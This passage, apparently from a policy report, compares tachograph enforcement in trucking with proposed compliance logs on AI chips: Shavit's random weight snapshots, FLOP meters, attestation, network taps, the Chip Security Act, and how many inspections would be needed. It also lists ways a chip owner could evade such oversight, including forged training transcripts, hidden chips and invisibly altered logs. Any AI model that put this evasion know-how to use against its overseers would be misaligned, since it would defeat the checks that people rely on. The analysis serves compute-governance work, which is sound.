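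Two action weeks coordinated by the European Labour Authority (ELA) show the effect of selection. In May 2026, inspectors found no offence in 272 of 556 vehicles (ELA, 2026). In another week, when inspectors used remote readers to help choose vehicles, only 56 of 368 checks found no offence, according to ELA's *inspection innovations used during road transport inspections*. Neither figure is a good estimate for all trucks on the road.

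The figures from checks at premises have similar problems. These checks found 26,926 offences involving recording equipment in 2019–2020 and 192,810 in 2021–2022, but cheating is unlikely to have increased sevenfold in two years. Much of the rise may come from the Netherlands, which increased the number of drivers it checked at premises by more than 800%. Recording equipment accounted for 53% of the offences it found in those checks.

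The ILT has also estimated that tachograph fraud causes €700 to €800 million of social damage a year in the Netherlands. Its inspectors point to tired drivers and unfair competition, but trans.info reports no calculation behind the total. The number of cheats can't be worked out from the total either, since €750 million could mean 37,500 trucks causing €20,000 of damage each or 7,500 causing €100,000 each. The estimate mainly shows that the inspectorate takes the problem seriously.

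A better estimate would require a full workshop examination of each truck in a random sample. If 20 out of 1,000 trucks had manipulated tachographs, the true rate would probably be between about 1% and 3%, excluding manipulation that workshops don't know how to find. No EU country seems to have published such a study. So far, the evidence supports only the conclusion that manipulation is common enough for police to find hundreds of cases in a week, and that they don't find every case.

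### Has recording made drivers behave better?

The EU's offence statistics don't show how common cheating is or how likely a cheat is to be caught. Inspectors found 2.6 offences per 100 days in 2015–2016, 2.7 in 2017–2018, 2.1 in 2019–2020 and 2.7 in 2021–2022. The rate did not fall steadily, even though digital tachographs were replacing paper discs throughout. But it depends on whom inspectors check and how carefully they look, so it could stay level even if conduct improved.

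Such figures are hard to interpret. Belgium's transport ministry carried out 20,456 checks on trucks and buses in 2025, down from 29,190 in 2015, but found 75% more offences, according to The Brussels Times' *Sharp increase in driving offences over 2025* (2026). Offences per 100 checks rose from about 13 to 33. Drivers may be breaking the rules more often, or inspectors may have become better at choosing which vehicles to check. The switch from a 28-day to a 56-day record at the end of 2024 could also explain part of the rise.

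Some national authorities told the Commission that more frequent checks teach employers and drivers the rules and correct their behaviour. This is plausible, but it is the opinion of the people who carry out the checks. German authorities, however, reported that drivers often record unloading as rest, which the tachograph cannot detect.

The United States is a better test case. Most truck drivers there had to replace paper logs with electronic logging devices in December 2017, and strict enforcement began in April 2018. Many large carriers already used electronic logs, so the mandate changed much less for them than for small carriers. *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) uses this difference to separate the mandate's effect from other changes in the industry.

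They found that drivers complied better with the limits on hours, especially at small carriers. But crashes, which the limits were meant to reduce, did not fall, and drivers committed more unsafe driving offences such as speeding. Drivers who could no longer stretch their hours were probably trying to cover the same distance in less time.

The same thing may not happen in Europe. EU trucks have speed limiters, so drivers who are short of time can't speed up as much, at least on motorways. EU drivers also used tachographs with paper discs before digital ones, whereas many American drivers filled in their logs by hand. Going digital was therefore probably a smaller change for European drivers, and any effect on their behaviour would be harder to detect.

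## What would a compliance log on an AI chip record, and does one exist?

No AI chip on sale seems to keep a compliance log of its own use. The closest design on paper is still Shavit's 2023 proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. (Chinchilla is a language model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train.)

Shavit wanted governments to be able to check compliance with rules on training large models, at home and abroad. A rule might cap the computation in a training run, ban certain training data, or require approval for models that score above a set level on a test of dangerous abilities. The design assumes that a chip owner will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply, which is also true of most dishonest hauliers.

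### What the chip would record

A large neural network does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into pieces called shards and load one onto each chip. A shard holds millions or billions of numbers, and every step of training changes them. At any moment, the chip's memory therefore holds the latest result of the training run. The log takes occasional samples of that result:

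1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. The chip sends a copy of its shard to the server's main processor, which saves it in the owner's own storage. This copy is the weight snapshot.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the shard.
4. The firmware writes the hash to permanent memory on the chip. No other software can write there, so the owner cannot delete or replace the hash.
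5. The chip resumes its work.

The owner keeps the large data snapshots, and the chip keeps only a short fingerprint, or hash, of each one. With a common type of hash, each entry takes 32 bytes. An altered snapshot would no longer match its hash.

The interruptions must come at random moments, because an owner who knew the timetable could swap in harmless weights just before each one and put the real weights back afterwards. A tachograph avoids this problem by recording every minute. Continuous copying would slow AI training too much, because training chips work in step, and when one freezes, the others may have to wait for it. In the worked examples, Shavit assumes an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days.

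### How one hash can expose a whole training run

An officer can read a tachograph entry but can't interpret a hash without the data it was computed from. Even the snapshot shows only one chip's share of the network. The owner must therefore keep a transcript of each training run, containing the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. These copies, called checkpoints, can take up terabytes each. Small runs need transcripts too, because nobody can tell from one chip's share how large the run was.

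The authority picks a chip at random and inspects it in the data centre or at a neutral site. The inspector checks the serial number to confirm that the owner has not secretly sold the chip, then reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The owner provides the snapshot from which each hash was computed and the transcript that explains it. The owner has already had to report hashes of the transcript, so it cannot substitute a new one when the inspector arrives.

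The inspector still has to check whether the transcript is true. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector repeats only short stretches. A computer starts from one checkpoint and carries out the recorded steps up to the next. The result should be very close to the owner's copy of that second checkpoint, though it won't be identical, because small random variations in the hardware add up. The check would run on an isolated group of chips that both sides trust, so that the owner's data stays secret.

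One hash can expose a whole run because a shard depends on all the training that came before it. To hide the use of forbidden data, an owner would have to invent a different training history that led to exactly the same shard, which would have more than 2^1,000,000 possible states even if each weight could take only two values. The transcript that accounts for one shard also covers the rest of the network, including the work of chips that nobody inspected.

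Suppose the law requires approval for any training run above 10^25 FLOP, and a company secretly trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip. Shavit puts the H100's speed at 10^15 FLOP per second. At full speed, the company's chips would do 8.64 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so the run would cross the threshold on day 12 and total about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Each chip would log about nine snapshots, or 90,000 across all the chips. About 78,000 of them would date from after training crossed the threshold, and any one of these could expose the company. If an inspector picked a chip with a snapshot from the end of day 37, the true transcript would show that training had already used 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company could refuse to hand over the transcript, but Shavit would treat that as a sign of guilt, as auditors do with missing accounts.

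### What the design leaves unsolved

The inspection works only if a false transcript is very hard to make, and nobody has yet shown that it is. Shavit borrowed the method of repeating short stretches of training from research on proving who trained a model, and other researchers have forged transcripts that passed the original test. A dishonest chip owner would have an advantage over those forgers, because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training run.

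Shavit suggests two defences. The first would require owners to start each run from weights that a known random-number generator produces, which would stop them from passing off one long run as several short ones. The second would require them to log a hash of the settings and training data before the run begins. Owners don't know at that point when the snapshots will come or what they will contain, so they cannot prepare a false history to match them. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the data does not exist until training is under way. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training advanced models, so this gap matters more than it did in 2023.

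The firmware also has to recognise training. AI chips can run climate models and other scientific software too, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell this work from training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* does describe software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested such software against owners who disguise their training.

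Even when a chip is clearly training a model, the firmware has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. The owner could declare where they are, and the firmware could log that part of memory with a copy of the program, so that an inspector could check the declaration later. A stricter and much more intrusive option would let chips run only programs that the authority had examined and signed in advance.

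Until researchers solve these problems, some chips would have to run without the logging firmware. Shavit would also like to exempt chips for teaching and small-scale research. The system could then show only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the owner had agreed to have monitored. An exempt chip also looks like any other, whereas an officer can see that a fire engine is exempt from the driving-time rules.

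Many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023 also lack the security features that the log needs. Governments may not be able to upgrade these chips or even find them. An owner with enough of them could train a model without leaving any log, so the system could reliably detect only training runs too large for the unmonitored chips. Owners of newer chips could also delay installing the logging firmware until just before an inspection. To prevent this, each chip would have to generate proof at an earlier date that it was already running the firmware.

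### Sending the hashes to a server

Shavit also describes a version that needs no special memory on the chip. The chip signs each hash, sends it to a server that the authority trusts, and cannot resume work until the server confirms receipt.

This would be routine reporting, though at random times rather than on a timetable. The authority would hold the hashes before any inspection, so the owner could not erase them by destroying the chip. A chip that cannot reach the server stays frozen. Storing the hashes on the chip instead suits data centres with no outside connection.

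The owner keeps the snapshots and transcripts in both versions, and the inspector examines them in the same way. The design for a log read on demand therefore differs fairly little from the design for routine reporting, and a government could start with one and move to the other.

### Counters, receipts and certificates

Under later proposals, chips would mostly record other things. The signed measurements in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* would come from a meter in a protected part of the chip. The meter would count clock cycles or some other measure of work.

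A meter is the closest match to a tachograph, because it gives a number that an inspector can compare with a legal limit. But a chip may work on many models in a month, and one model may need thousands of chips, so a total for each chip doesn't show how much computation went into any one model. The owner could also spread a training run across several data centres or companies so that no inspector saw all of it.

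*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect the totals to a model. A tamper-proof case would hold the AI chip and a second, simpler processor that reads everything going in and out. Whenever the chip passes on an intermediate result, the second processor would attach a signed receipt for the computation used to produce it. If three chips put 2, 3 and 4 units of computation into a result, the combined receipt would show 9 units. If the owner wants to keep the exact figure private, the receipt could instead show only that the total is under 10.

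Receipts can help show that a company did not carry out a secret training run. If the receipts for all its work add up to the full capacity of its chips, no capacity is left for one. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge some open problems. For example, an owner could feed in the results of earlier computation disguised as ordinary training data.

Their design began as a built-in limit. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the original idea, proposed that the second processor check each computation on the spot against agreed rules. The hope was that this would make chip registers, location tracking and human inspections unnecessary.

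A year later, Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least in early versions. A processor cannot measure whether a user has malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety requirements precisely enough for a device to check them, so some information would have to go to an authority. Governments also could not reasonably trust new hardware and software to have almost no flaws, so they would need to inspect the chips physically from time to time. That would require a register of who owned the chips and where they were. A built-in limit would therefore need much of the same infrastructure as a log.

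*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes something closer to a complete usage log. When loading a job, the owner would declare whether it was training or everyday use of a finished model, and where the weights and data were. Software on the chip would check the declaration, or sign a record that an inspector could check later. The result would be a certificate stating which code and data had produced a particular model.

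An owner might delete an awkward certificate, so the chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it had issued. The tachograph's motion sensor keeps its own count of pulses for a similar reason. Alternatively, each certificate could state how many chip-hours it covered. In a 30-day month, 1,000 chips have 720,000 chip-hours available. If the certificates covered only 600,000, the owner would have to explain the other 120,000, perhaps by showing that some chips had been idle.

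### Recording from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check whether states are complying with an AI agreement, and the log on the chip is one of them. Two others use separate devices, which are network taps that copy the data passing between chips or servers and sensors that measure things like power use. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Each method is meant to provide separate evidence, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once.

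Some of the separate devices could work with existing chips, which is a large advantage. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips could withstand attack by a determined state, and they note that hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, according to one estimate, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

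Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a design based on network taps for rival states that do not trust each other's chips. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The taps copy the data moving between the owner's servers and send signed hashes of it to the inspecting state, while the owner keeps the readable data. Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to load the matching data into an isolated computer system, which releases only the kind of answer both sides agreed on in advance.

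This combines routine reporting of the hashes with inspection of the data on demand. Both sides would also repeat the key calculations on their own processors and compare the results, so neither would have to rely on a chip made by the other. Guards, cameras and inspections would protect the wiring.

Cankaya argues that a total FLOP count is too coarse for such an agreement because it cannot show which model a data centre was running or what the model was doing. The taps would instead capture evidence of every pass through a model. Baker and colleagues point out that a tap on a 100-gigabyte-per-second connection would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the system would have to keep only a sample or condense the data as it arrived.

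The design ambitiously aims to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, preferably under 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Cankaya presents it as a working draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes. Cankaya also acknowledges a problem that will be familiar to tachograph inspectors. A hash mismatch might be caused by cheating or by a random computer error, and the two states would need an agreed way to find out which.

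### What existing chips can do

Some of the parts for a log are already on the market. Nvidia's H100 has secure boot, so it starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. It also supports attestation, in which the chip uses keys built in during manufacture to sign a statement of what firmware it is running, so that another computer can check it. Its confidential computing feature isolates and encrypts a customer's work so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it.

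Companies developed these features mainly to protect customers who rent chips in the cloud, but the features also have some use in oversight. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. On the H100, the protection covers work on only one chip at a time, while a large training run needs thousands. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had suggested its next generation of chips would protect work spread across several chips.

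Attestation describes the chip at the moment of the check, but a log has to cover the months before it. An owner could load the approved firmware for the check and run other firmware the rest of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest a protected counter that counts every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. The tachograph's record of power interruptions serves a similar purpose.

The H100 can also count its FLOP, instructions, memory use and traffic with other chips. But Nvidia designed these counters to help engineers find faults, and software can access them through the firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore describes them as the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat.

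A cloud company's billing records are probably the closest thing to a usage log today. They show how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long, and the company may also hold data on power and network use. But they do not cover companies that run their own chips. Like a haulier's fuel invoices, they are useful for cross-checking, but unlike tachograph records, they are not designed to resist fraud by the company that keeps them.

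The same paper rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. A mechanism is "near-term" if it needs engineering work but no basic research, and "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype. The table lists five of these mechanisms with their April 2026 ratings, alongside the parts of the tachograph system that do roughly the same job.

| Job | In trucking | For AI chips | Rating for AI chips |
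|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the activity | Motion sensor and vehicle unit | FLOP counter on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Show what the activity was | Record of driving, work and rest | Proof of training, including Shavit's snapshots | Requires R&D |
| Show which device made the record | Digital signature | Remote attestation | Near-term with existing features; requires R&D if it must resist a hostile state |
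| Keep track of the devices | Vehicle registration | Chip register | Near-term |
| Check the record | Roadside and premises checks | Physical inspection | Currently deployable |

Inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but the chips have no compliance log for them to read. The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes of its rule-checking hardware by the end of 2025, but the April 2026 ratings still list that technology among those that require R&D.

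The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If development had begun in April 2026, logs would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. The digital tachograph took longer. In 2010, 12 years after Anderson studied the planned device, only about a quarter of vehicles with tachographs had a digital one.

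### What US law and Nvidia's software cover

US lawmakers have focused on where AI chips are rather than what they compute. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced on 15 May 2025. It would require companies such as Nvidia to add location verification to their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill aims to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the agency enforcing US export controls has too few resources to trace chips through long supply chains.

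One way to verify location is to time a chip's replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the software version of this method as near-term and cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

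Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed computer chips, had originally also wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a valid export licence, Reuters reported shortly before the bill's introduction. The draft act contained no compulsory off-switch, and it put off more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down or collecting data from them remotely, until after a feasibility study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

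The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods. They include inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The department would have up to a year after the act became law to require one of these methods for exported chips.

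None of these methods needs a stored log of what the chip has computed. Similar rules for trucks would require proof of which country a truck was in, but no record of how long its driver had been driving.

The bill's wording on inspections may also be too weak. It refers to "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic checks need not be random. An owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment out beforehand, or borrow back chips it had passed on to someone else. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the objection is sound, and Shavit's snapshots have to come at random moments for the same reason.

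The chip industry opposes the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it in November 2026.

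Nvidia has publicly opposed built-in off-switches and hidden access to its chips, arguing that attackers could exploit them. However, Shavit notes that the company has used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips. A log that only records use would avoid the risk of an attacker switching off a data centre, but it would still add firmware that an attacker could target.

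In December 2025, Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor the performance of their own chips across several data centres. It could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), but Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Nothing in the reports suggests that Fleet Intelligence keeps a protected record for an inspector.

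The Chip Security Act could become law as part of the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support on 3 December for a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, and that committee members want to include them in the defence bill. Even if the Act passes in its March form, a usage log would need a separate rule.

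## How many chips would have to be inspected?

An inspector does not have to check every chip to find a forbidden training run. In the previous section's example, a company secretly trained a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, and nearly all of those chips logged at least one incriminating snapshot. If the company owns 100,000 chips, a chip picked at random has about a 1 in 10 chance of exposing the run. The chance of finding no evidence on 22 randomly chosen chips is about 0.9^22, or just under 10%, so inspecting 22 chips would give about a 90% chance of catching the company.

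*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* turns this reasoning into a formula. It also covers smaller runs, larger fleets and chips that happen to log nothing.

### The formula

The formula uses six inputs to calculate s, the number of chips to inspect in each round. The last column shows the values for a worked example from Shavit's paper, a run of about 10^25 FLOP.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
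|---|---|---|
| H | Size of the forbidden run, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| a | FLOP that one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100 at full speed) |
| T | Days from one round of inspections to the next | 30 |
| C | Number of chips in the owner's fleet | 100,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| p | Chance of catching the run that the inspector wants | 0.9 |

If the run lasts for one round, the calculation has five steps:

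1. One chip does a × T FLOP in 30 days, so the run needs at least H / (a × T) chips. That is 3,819.
2. Dividing by C gives the run's share of the fleet, 3.82%.
3. Some chips in the run will have no snapshot, because snapshots come at random moments. The chance that a chip logs none in T days is e^(−f × T), which is 5% here. The other 95% of chips log at least one.
4. Multiplying the two shares gives r, the chance that a randomly chosen chip exposes the run: r = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × T)). Here r is 3.63%.
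5. The chance that s inspections all miss is (1 − r)^s. The inspector wants this to be no more than 1 − p, which means that s must be at least ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − r).

In the example, s is 62.3, so the inspector would have to check 63 chips every 30 days, or about 770 a year. This is less than 1% of the fleet.

Only computation beyond the legal limit counts toward H, because a snapshot from before the run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation. The owner could still have stopped in time. The 90% therefore applies to a run that reaches at least twice the limit. If a run reached only 1.5 times the limit, the inspector would need twice as many inspections, about 1,500 a year. Shavit thinks missing the smaller violations may not matter much, because models improve slowly as computation increases.

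### What changes the number

| Case | Chips in the run | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3,819 of 100,000 | 770 |
| Fleet ten times larger | 3,819 of 1,000,000 | 7,700 |
| Run ten times smaller | 382 of 100,000 | 7,700 |
| Both | 382 of 1,000,000 | 77,000 |
| Chips three times faster | 1,273 of 100,000 | 2,300 |

The number of inspections depends mainly on what share of the fleet's computing capacity the run uses. Making the fleet ten times larger therefore has the same effect as making the run ten times smaller. If the fleet and the run both grew tenfold, the number of inspections would not change.

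Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of inspections. More frequent snapshots help very little, since 95% of the chips in the run already have one after 30 days. But if snapshots were taken only once every 100 days, the inspector would need about 2,800 inspections a year.

An owner who used fewer chips for longer would be almost as likely to be caught. With a tenth of the chips, the run would take ten times as long, so the inspector would have ten rounds to find it instead of one. In the worked example, the chance of detection falls by less than one percentage point.

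Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely. The run in the example produces about 11,500 snapshots however many chips the owner uses. With 3,819 chips, each holds an average of three snapshots, and about 3,600 chips hold evidence. If the owner used all 100,000 chips for a little over a day, most of the snapshots would be on different chips, and about 10,800 chips would hold evidence.

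The formula also assumes that the owner's chips work at full speed throughout, which favours an owner who cheats. At 40% of full speed, the same run would take two and a half times as much chip time and leave more snapshots. About 300 inspections a year would then be enough.

### How many inspectors?

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover the whole world. The estimate treats all AI chips as one fleet and rests on these assumptions:

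- The world has ten million AI chips, more than five times the stock in 2022.
- Each chip is three times as fast as an H100.
- The inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end.
- One inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

With these inputs, the formula gives about 232,000 inspections a year. Shavit compares this result with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had 280 active nuclear inspectors in 2021. The EU has about 61 times as many officers trained to analyse digital tachograph records (17,081).

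The last assumption is the least certain. An inspector who checks 1,000 chips a year must check four or five every working day, which may be realistic if owners send their chips to a central site. If each inspector managed only 200 a year, the world would need about 1,160 inspectors. The estimate also leaves out the staff who would keep track of the chips and run the computers that check the training transcripts.

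Shavit chose the number and speed of the chips to allow for several years of growth, and the world has probably already passed that point. Ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, equal 30 million H100s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the total sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It released the data on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

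Li estimates that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), while Emberson estimates that it has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). If the total was 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, these rates imply roughly 36 to 45 million by December.

Shavit's guess about speed was close too. According to Josh You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined capacity was that of two million H100s, or about 2.5 H100s per TPU.

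With a world fleet of 40 million H100-equivalents, the formula gives about 310,000 inspections a year, which would take about 310 inspectors at Shavit's rate. Inspectors would have to pick fast chips more often than slow ones, because a cheater who used only the fastest chips would need fewer chips.

Checking the chips of a single large company would take far fewer inspectors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, which would be around two million H100-equivalents. For a fleet of that size, the formula gives about 15,000 inspections a year, or the work of 15 inspectors.

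### What happens when training needs less computation

All these figures are for a training run of about 10^25 FLOP. As training methods become more efficient, developers can build an equally capable model with a smaller run, which is harder to detect.

In December 2026, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to an OpenAI proposal for common limits on AI development. Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The post attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

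Some Claude models took much less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10^26 could miss some capable models, and that the company had been recommending 10^25 since June.

The lower threshold would give inspectors ten times as much work. The table assumes a world fleet of 40 million H100-equivalents and 1,000 inspections per inspector a year.

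| Size of run to catch | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 31,000 | 31 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 310,000 | 310 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.1 million | 3,100 |

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. The worry is that unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

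Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, so its strongest models, such as Claude Fable, may have taken more computation. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the methods developed in 2026 would cut this to about 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest the most capable models are still at the easier end of the table.

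The growth in the number of inspections needed is more worrying than the current number. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, as in Nesov's guess for 2026, and the world's chip fleet kept growing 2.6 to 3.3 times a year, the number of inspections needed to catch a model with that ability would rise eight- to tenfold a year. A force of 310 inspectors would have to grow to between 2,400 and 3,100 within a year, and to tens of thousands the year after.

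Shavit foresaw this problem but expected the most worrying runs to be among the largest of their time, and so to remain easy to find. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring each new generation of models as it appears, but it does not help a government that wants to keep a particular ability, such as designing weapons, permanently out of reach.

### Why trucks take more checks

Inspecting a small share of chips can work because a large training run leaves evidence on thousands of them, and the inspector needs to find only one.

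Truck drivers mostly cheat separately. Suppose that 3,819 trucks in a fleet of 100,000 have manipulated tachographs, the same share as the chips in the example. Even if officers recognise every false record, checking 63 trucks at random will catch two or three of these drivers on average, and more than 3,800 others can keep cheating. To catch 90%, officers would have to check about 90,000 trucks.

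The contrast is weaker when a haulier orders its drivers to cheat, because one manipulated tachograph can lead inspectors to the company's files and its other trucks. Some rules for AI chips would also resemble those for trucks. If a law banned the resale of chips to certain countries, for example, each smuggled chip would be a separate offence, and finding one would not necessarily lead to the rest.

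### Every chip must be on a register

The formula works only if the inspector can choose from all the owner's chips. If the owner trains a model entirely on chips the inspector doesn't know about, the chance of detection is zero no matter how many other chips the inspector checks.

A fairly small number of hidden chips could be enough for a forbidden run. At full speed, 317 H100s could do 10^25 FLOP in a year, and so could about 127 chips that were each 2.5 times as fast. If the world's fleet were made up entirely of these faster chips, there would be about 16 million of them. A register that missed one chip in every 125,000 could therefore miss enough for a forbidden run, if one owner had them all. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the owner would need to hide about 1,270 of the faster chips.

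Shavit proposes starting the register at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, so monitors could count the chips as they left the production line. The register would then track each chip by serial number to its final owner. If a chip disappeared on the way, the last known holder would be responsible. Owners would have to report sales and damaged chips, and a claim that many chips had been lost or destroyed could trigger an investigation. The serial-number check at each inspection would also show whether the register was still accurate.

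The register would have to reach well beyond the best-known AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A register that starts with new chips would also miss those already sold. Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding hidden data centres and large collections of chips scattered over many sites as separate from checking the data centres known to states.

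### Owners must not share a run unnoticed

Several owners could each contribute a few chips to the same run. Suppose ten companies own 100,000 chips each, and each contributes 382 to a run. If an inspector checks 63 chips at only one of these companies, the chance of finding the run is about 20%, compared with about 90% if that company had supplied all 3,820 chips. This matters most for inspections between states, because a government could order several companies to take part.

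Inspectors can solve this by treating all the companies as one fleet. If they check 63 chips at each of the ten, they again have about a 90% chance of exposing the run in at least one inspection. That takes 7,700 inspections a year across the ten companies, the same as for a single owner with a million chips. Shavit therefore suggests monitoring every owner in the world in the background, but acknowledges that this may be feasible only for the largest runs.

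### The logs must be true or visibly altered

The formula counts an inspection as a success if the chip has an incriminating snapshot or shows signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, but hopes that most such attacks cause damage an inspector can see, especially if the chip's packaging shows when someone has opened it.

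If inspectors sometimes overlook the damage, they can compensate by checking more chips. If each inspection of a damaged chip had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding the damage, the worked example would need about 7,700 inspections a year instead of 770.

But an owner who finds a way to alter logs invisibly would probably use it on every chip in the run. Every inspection would then fail for the same reason, so inspecting more chips would not help. A convincing false transcript would have the same effect, because it could explain the snapshots on all the chips. One undetectable method could therefore hide an entire training run, whereas a new way to manipulate truck tachographs protects only the drivers who have bought it.

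## What is gained and lost by leaving the log in the device?

Random inspections can catch a large forbidden training run, but only after some or all of the training is done. An authority that leaves the log with the owner accepts this delay in return for secrecy. How much secrecy the owner gets depends on who may read the log and for what purpose, and on whether those rules last. The EU has had such rules for smart tachographs since 2014.

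### Who may read a tachograph, and why

Under EU Regulation 165/2014, control authorities and the vehicle's operator may read tachograph data at any time. The operator has access so that it can meet its legal duties, such as downloading the files. Authorities may process drivers' personal data only to check compliance with a fixed list of laws.

The rules on position data are stricter. No user may access the positions that a smart tachograph uses only for its own checks. The tachograph must delete these positions as soon as they are no longer needed, so nobody can later get a truck's full route from it.

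Radio readings have other limits besides the three-hour deletion rule and the ban on automatic fines. Officers may receive only the kinds of data on a closed list, and may share that data only with authorities that check driving and rest times and with courts in an ongoing case. Operators must also tell their drivers that these readings are possible, since a driver would not notice one.

Some of these protections match advice that the EU's privacy watchdog, the European Data Protection Supervisor (2011), gave on the Commission's draft. The Supervisor wanted the law to list all the data officers could read by radio, so that everything else would be off limits. The draft had listed only the data they could not read. The Supervisor also argued that a reading taken without the driver's knowledge should lead only to a proper check with the driver present. The final law adopted both recommendations,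 though it lengthened the deletion period from two hours to three.

Drivers got less protection from their employers. The European Data Protection Supervisor wanted the law to forbid devices whose main purpose is to let employers follow drivers' movements live, but the regulation's articles on data protection and smart tachographs contain no such ban. They do require a driver's consent before an outside device connected to the tachograph can use personal data, including positions. The Supervisor had warned that this consent might not be freely given, because employers can pressure their drivers.

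### Did the limits hold?

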